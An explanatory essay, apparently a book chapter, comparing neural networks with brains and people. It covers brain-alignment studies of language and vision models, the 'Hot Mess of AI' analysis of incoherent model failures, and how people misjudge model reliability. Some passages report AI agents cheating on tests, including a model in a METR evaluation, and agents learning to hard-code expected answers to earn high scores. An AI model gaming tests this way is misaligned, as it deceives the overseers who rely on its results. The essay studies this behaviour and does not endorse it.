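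The researchers fitted encoding models to five sets of recordings from the brain's language network, the regions that respond to sentences much more than to lists of non-words. They held out whole stories or topics to avoid inflated scores. From each neural network, they used only the 128 units that best distinguished language from non-language. Otherwise larger networks would have an advantage, because an encoding model could use 4,096 values per token from the largest Pythia model but only 128 from the smallest.

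Untrained networks had about half the alignment of trained ones. Alignment hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens of training, then rose sharply and peaked after 2 billion to 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through. After that it levelled off or declined. Scores on grammar tests levelled off at about the same stage, while scores on tests of world knowledge and common sense kept rising. When every network supplied the same number of units, size did not reliably predict alignment.

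AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the models with the reading times of 180 people. Early in training, a model's alignment with the brain rose together with its ability to predict which words people read slowly. After about 2 billion tokens this relationship weakened, and in larger models it eventually reversed. The researchers conclude that models lose their resemblance to human language processing as they become better than people at predicting words.

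*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports the link with grammar. In most people, language depends more on the left half of the brain. As one model trained, the gap in how well it predicted activity in the left and right halves changed between 5 billion and 13 billion tokens, just as the model began to write well-formed sentences. Its scores in mathematics and common-sense reasoning did not follow this timing.

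The levelling off is limited evidence that models become less like people as they grow, because the brain's language network does little besides process language. People with damage confined to it can lose their language and still do arithmetic and reason. There is therefore no reason to expect a model that learns more physics to match this network better, though it might better match other parts of the brain. Ismayilzada and colleagues found a hint of this in people thinking of unusual uses for objects. Larger models more closely matched their activity in brain networks associated with creativity. Size made no significant difference for a non-creative task, or for a brain network that deals with movement and touch.

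Some studies find that larger language models are more brain-like in general. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) reported this, although training models to follow human preferences had more effect than making them larger. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), models with 1 billion weights did about as well on language tests as models with 3 billion, but matched the brain markedly less well. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that the order of the layers in nine trained models matched the order of brain responses to speech, and attributes this to model size and the amount of context.

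Some of the disagreement may come from the number of values available to the encoding model. Some may come from the measure, since two systems can go through similar stages in the same order without a higher overall score. Reaching a minimum size may also help, with little benefit from growing further. None of these results supports a general rule that a bigger language model is more like a brain.

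### Vision models that improved and diverged

Vision models give a clearer warning against extrapolation. In 2014, researchers found that models that were better at recognising objects also matched monkeys' neurons more closely, so it was reasonable to expect both to keep improving.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks against recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. As networks improved on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, they became worse at predicting the neurons' responses. A small network that correctly labelled 74.3% of the photographs predicted those responses as well as a much larger one that correctly labelled 84.9%.

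*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found the same reversal in a public collection of results from other recordings. This makes it less likely that the earlier result arose only because each monkey saw just 14 images, or because the electrodes were in regions that respond strongly to faces. In the public collection, the best match with the neurons improved until accuracy reached about 70%, and then declined. One network from 2023 labelled objects better than people did, but it matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

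They also asked people to highlight the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. Beyond a certain accuracy, the match got worse. The most accurate networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. These help identify the object in photographs collected from the internet, so a network can score better without using the same parts of the picture as a person would.

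The divergence can be avoided. When the researchers also rewarded a network during training for relying on the parts people had highlighted, it kept its accuracy and predicted the neurons' activity significantly better than before. The divergence therefore seems to depend more on the choice of data and objective than on any basic difference between networks and brains.

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers trained versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, varying one factor at a time, and compared them with brain recordings from people. As the number of weights rose from 21 million to 1.1 billion, the average correlation with fMRI data rose from 0.096 to 0.107. Most of the gain was in areas far from the early stages of vision.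 The largest networks trained on the most photographs of ordinary human surroundings matched best.

This is a better-controlled test of size than a comparison of existing networks, which differ in many ways at once. The gain is reliable but small. A network with about 50 times as many weights did about 10% better. Other results are mixed. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025) found that larger networks were more brain-like in one standard family of vision transformers, but less brain-like in a family that learned by imitating another network. *Only Brains Align with Brains* found that very different vision models often get similar alignment scores, which makes any ranking by a single score doubtful.

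Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks and fitted curves like those for the loss. One curve describes how well the networks matched neurons, and the other how closely they matched the pattern of objects that primates confuse with one another. If c is the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted scores are:

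match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 / c^0.16

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 / c^0.06

| Training computation | Match with neurons | Match with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ operations | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² operations | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The lower rows assume that the curves continue to hold at such scales, but the vision results since 2014 are a good reason not to count on that. Within the range of the experiments, the networks' confusions kept becoming more like those of primates after the match with neurons had almost stopped improving. A network's mistakes can therefore become more humanlike with scale even if its internal activity does not. This is compatible with Linsley and colleagues' finding that accurate networks rely on different parts of the picture than primates do, because two networks can confuse the same objects for different reasons.

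### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A model's failures can also differ in kind. An agent that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction again and again, while an unreliable one might fail differently on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models grow and tasks get harder. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

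error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. On programming tasks, the right result was passing every test. Three invented agents working on a task with four tests illustrate the measure.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
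| Always passes the same two tests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on programming and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. In every setting, incoherence was higher on the tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but much less consistent.

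A model that starts with an unpromising approach may both write more and reach an unusual answer, so longer reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, incoherence usually fell slightly. Averaging several answers also reduced the variance, as expected mathematically.

The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion weights, made fewer mistakes on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

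Hägele and colleagues then trained small transformers to imitate an optimisation algorithm as it moved step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the transformers got larger, their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistent error). This suggests that a learned optimiser could have a roughly correct objective and still pursue it erratically. But the researchers trained these networks to copy an optimiser, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary training would produce one.

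The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One of its arguments is that language models are not optimisers by default, because only a tiny share of all possible systems would optimise a fixed score. But almost any exact property is rare among possible systems, including the ability to translate French. Training doesn't choose a system at random, so a property's rarity is weak evidence about whether a trained system will have it.

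RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that "incoherence" here doesn't have its ordinary meaning, and that the experiments wouldn't justify conclusions about future AI whatever their results. The table supports the first objection, since the agent with the highest incoherence is also by far the best. If an agent is equally likely to pass every test, its incoherence equals its success rate, so improvement alone can raise the measure. Improvement can't explain the results on long tasks, though, where models did worse and were still more incoherent.

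*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that it combines failures with different causes and remedies. A more basic difficulty is that bias and goals don't always go together. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has high bias, but it may just have learned a false fact. And an agent with a consistent goal of passing its tests dishonestly may cheat in a different way on each attempt.

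Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had sensible scores, and they expect that with a badly chosen training score, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model often cheated, is closer to that case. The paper is therefore good evidence that current models are unreliable over long tasks, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if they became reliable.

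### What people expect a model to get wrong

People who decide where to use a model rarely have a scaling law for the task. They see the model succeed or fail a few times and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 such guesses across 79 tasks. People generalised in regular ways. For example, they expected someone who had answered a hard question to manage an easier one on a related subject.

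This works fairly well for people, whose abilities tend to go together, but GPT-4 could solve difficult problems and still miscount letters. The researchers found that when mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Suppose a weak model gets 92% of ordinary questions right but fails so obviously on unusual ones that people stop asking them. A stronger model gets 98% of ordinary questions right and only half of the unusual ones, but it seems so capable that people ask it both kinds. If a fifth of their questions are unusual, the stronger model is right only 88% of the time, compared with 92% for the weaker one.

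Later experiments suggest the same. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people took an AI's failure on a task they considered easy as strong evidence that it would do badly in general, even when the failure wasn't strong evidence of this. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several generations of language models and found that questions people consider harder were also harder for the models, but that the models made some mistakes at every level of difficulty. Larger models with more post-training also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided answering.

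How hard people find a task therefore helps predict whether a model will succeed at it, but it can't identify a range of easy tasks on which the model is safe to trust. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues replaced intuition about difficulty with ratings on 18 scales of the knowledge and abilities a question demands. They then used a model's record on those scales to predict whether it would get a new question right. This worked better than predictors trained directly on the wording of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tests. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes, but it is still wrong to assume that any model is reliable on a task because people find it easy.

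### How the five positions have done

None of the five positions described earlier included a dated or numerical prediction about larger networks, so the evidence can favour a position without confirming it.

| Position | Evidence for its prediction | Evidence against it, or still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A fitted function and nothing more | The loss falls along a smooth curve | Success on unfamiliar games, and a Sokoban agent that plans on new boards |
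| The brain is a fitted function too | Vision networks trained on more everyday photographs match the brain better | Alignment with the language network levels off early |
| A simple goal can build complicated processing | Intermediate steps and planned rhymes inside language models | No forecast of which procedures will appear |
| Optimisation may produce another optimiser | Search inside the Sokoban agent | No clear increase in internal search with the size of language models |
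| Capable but unlike us | Post-training improves models and makes their choices less human | Some mistakes in vision have become more human with scale |

The view that a network is only a fitted function was most accurate about the loss, which measures the fit. Its other prediction, that networks would keep failing on unfamiliar inputs, was less accurate. A defender could say that ARC-AGI-3's games resemble something in the training data, but the same could be said of any success.

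The prediction from Hasson and colleagues' view of the brain should be narrower. Wider experience can make a network more like a person if the experience and the objective are humanlike, as in the vision network that learned from the parts of images people had highlighted. Simply adding more data doesn't have this effect.

No test has contradicted the view that a simple goal can produce complicated processing, partly because it leads to so few predictions. Hubinger and colleagues expected more capable networks to be more likely to use search, which is easier to prove wrong. The Sokoban agent shows that training can produce search, but a proper test would require taking the same internal measurements in a series of networks that differ only in size. Millidge expected gradual improvement with diminishing returns, which fits the loss well but fits agents less well, because they use their loop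 to search as well as drawing on what they learned in training.

Karpathy's position, that networks are capable but unlike people, has predicted results best so far. The prediction is loose, because we can always find some difference between networks and people, but it correctly allowed for networks to become more capable without becoming more like people. It also included the condition "unless training changes", which the vision experiments support.

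### Where each analogy misleads

Comparing a model with a person is most useful when the model is close to the human text it learned from. If people stumble over the stew and the stove, we can expect a pre-trained model to stumble too. The comparison misleads when people use it to infer one ability from another, or to predict whether a mistake will recur. Unlike a person, a model that can prove a theorem may fail to count the letters in a word. Its strange mistakes may also disappear when someone asks again, whereas a person will often repeat them the next day.

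Comparing a model with an optimisation algorithm helps predict what training will encourage. If an agent can earn a high score by writing the expected answers into its code, developers should expect some agents to learn to do so. The comparison misleads when people treat the trained network as if it were still reducing its training loss, or assume that it holds one goal steadily through a long task. Either assumption makes the model seem more single-minded, and more competent at achieving a goal, than the ones Hägele and colleagues measured.
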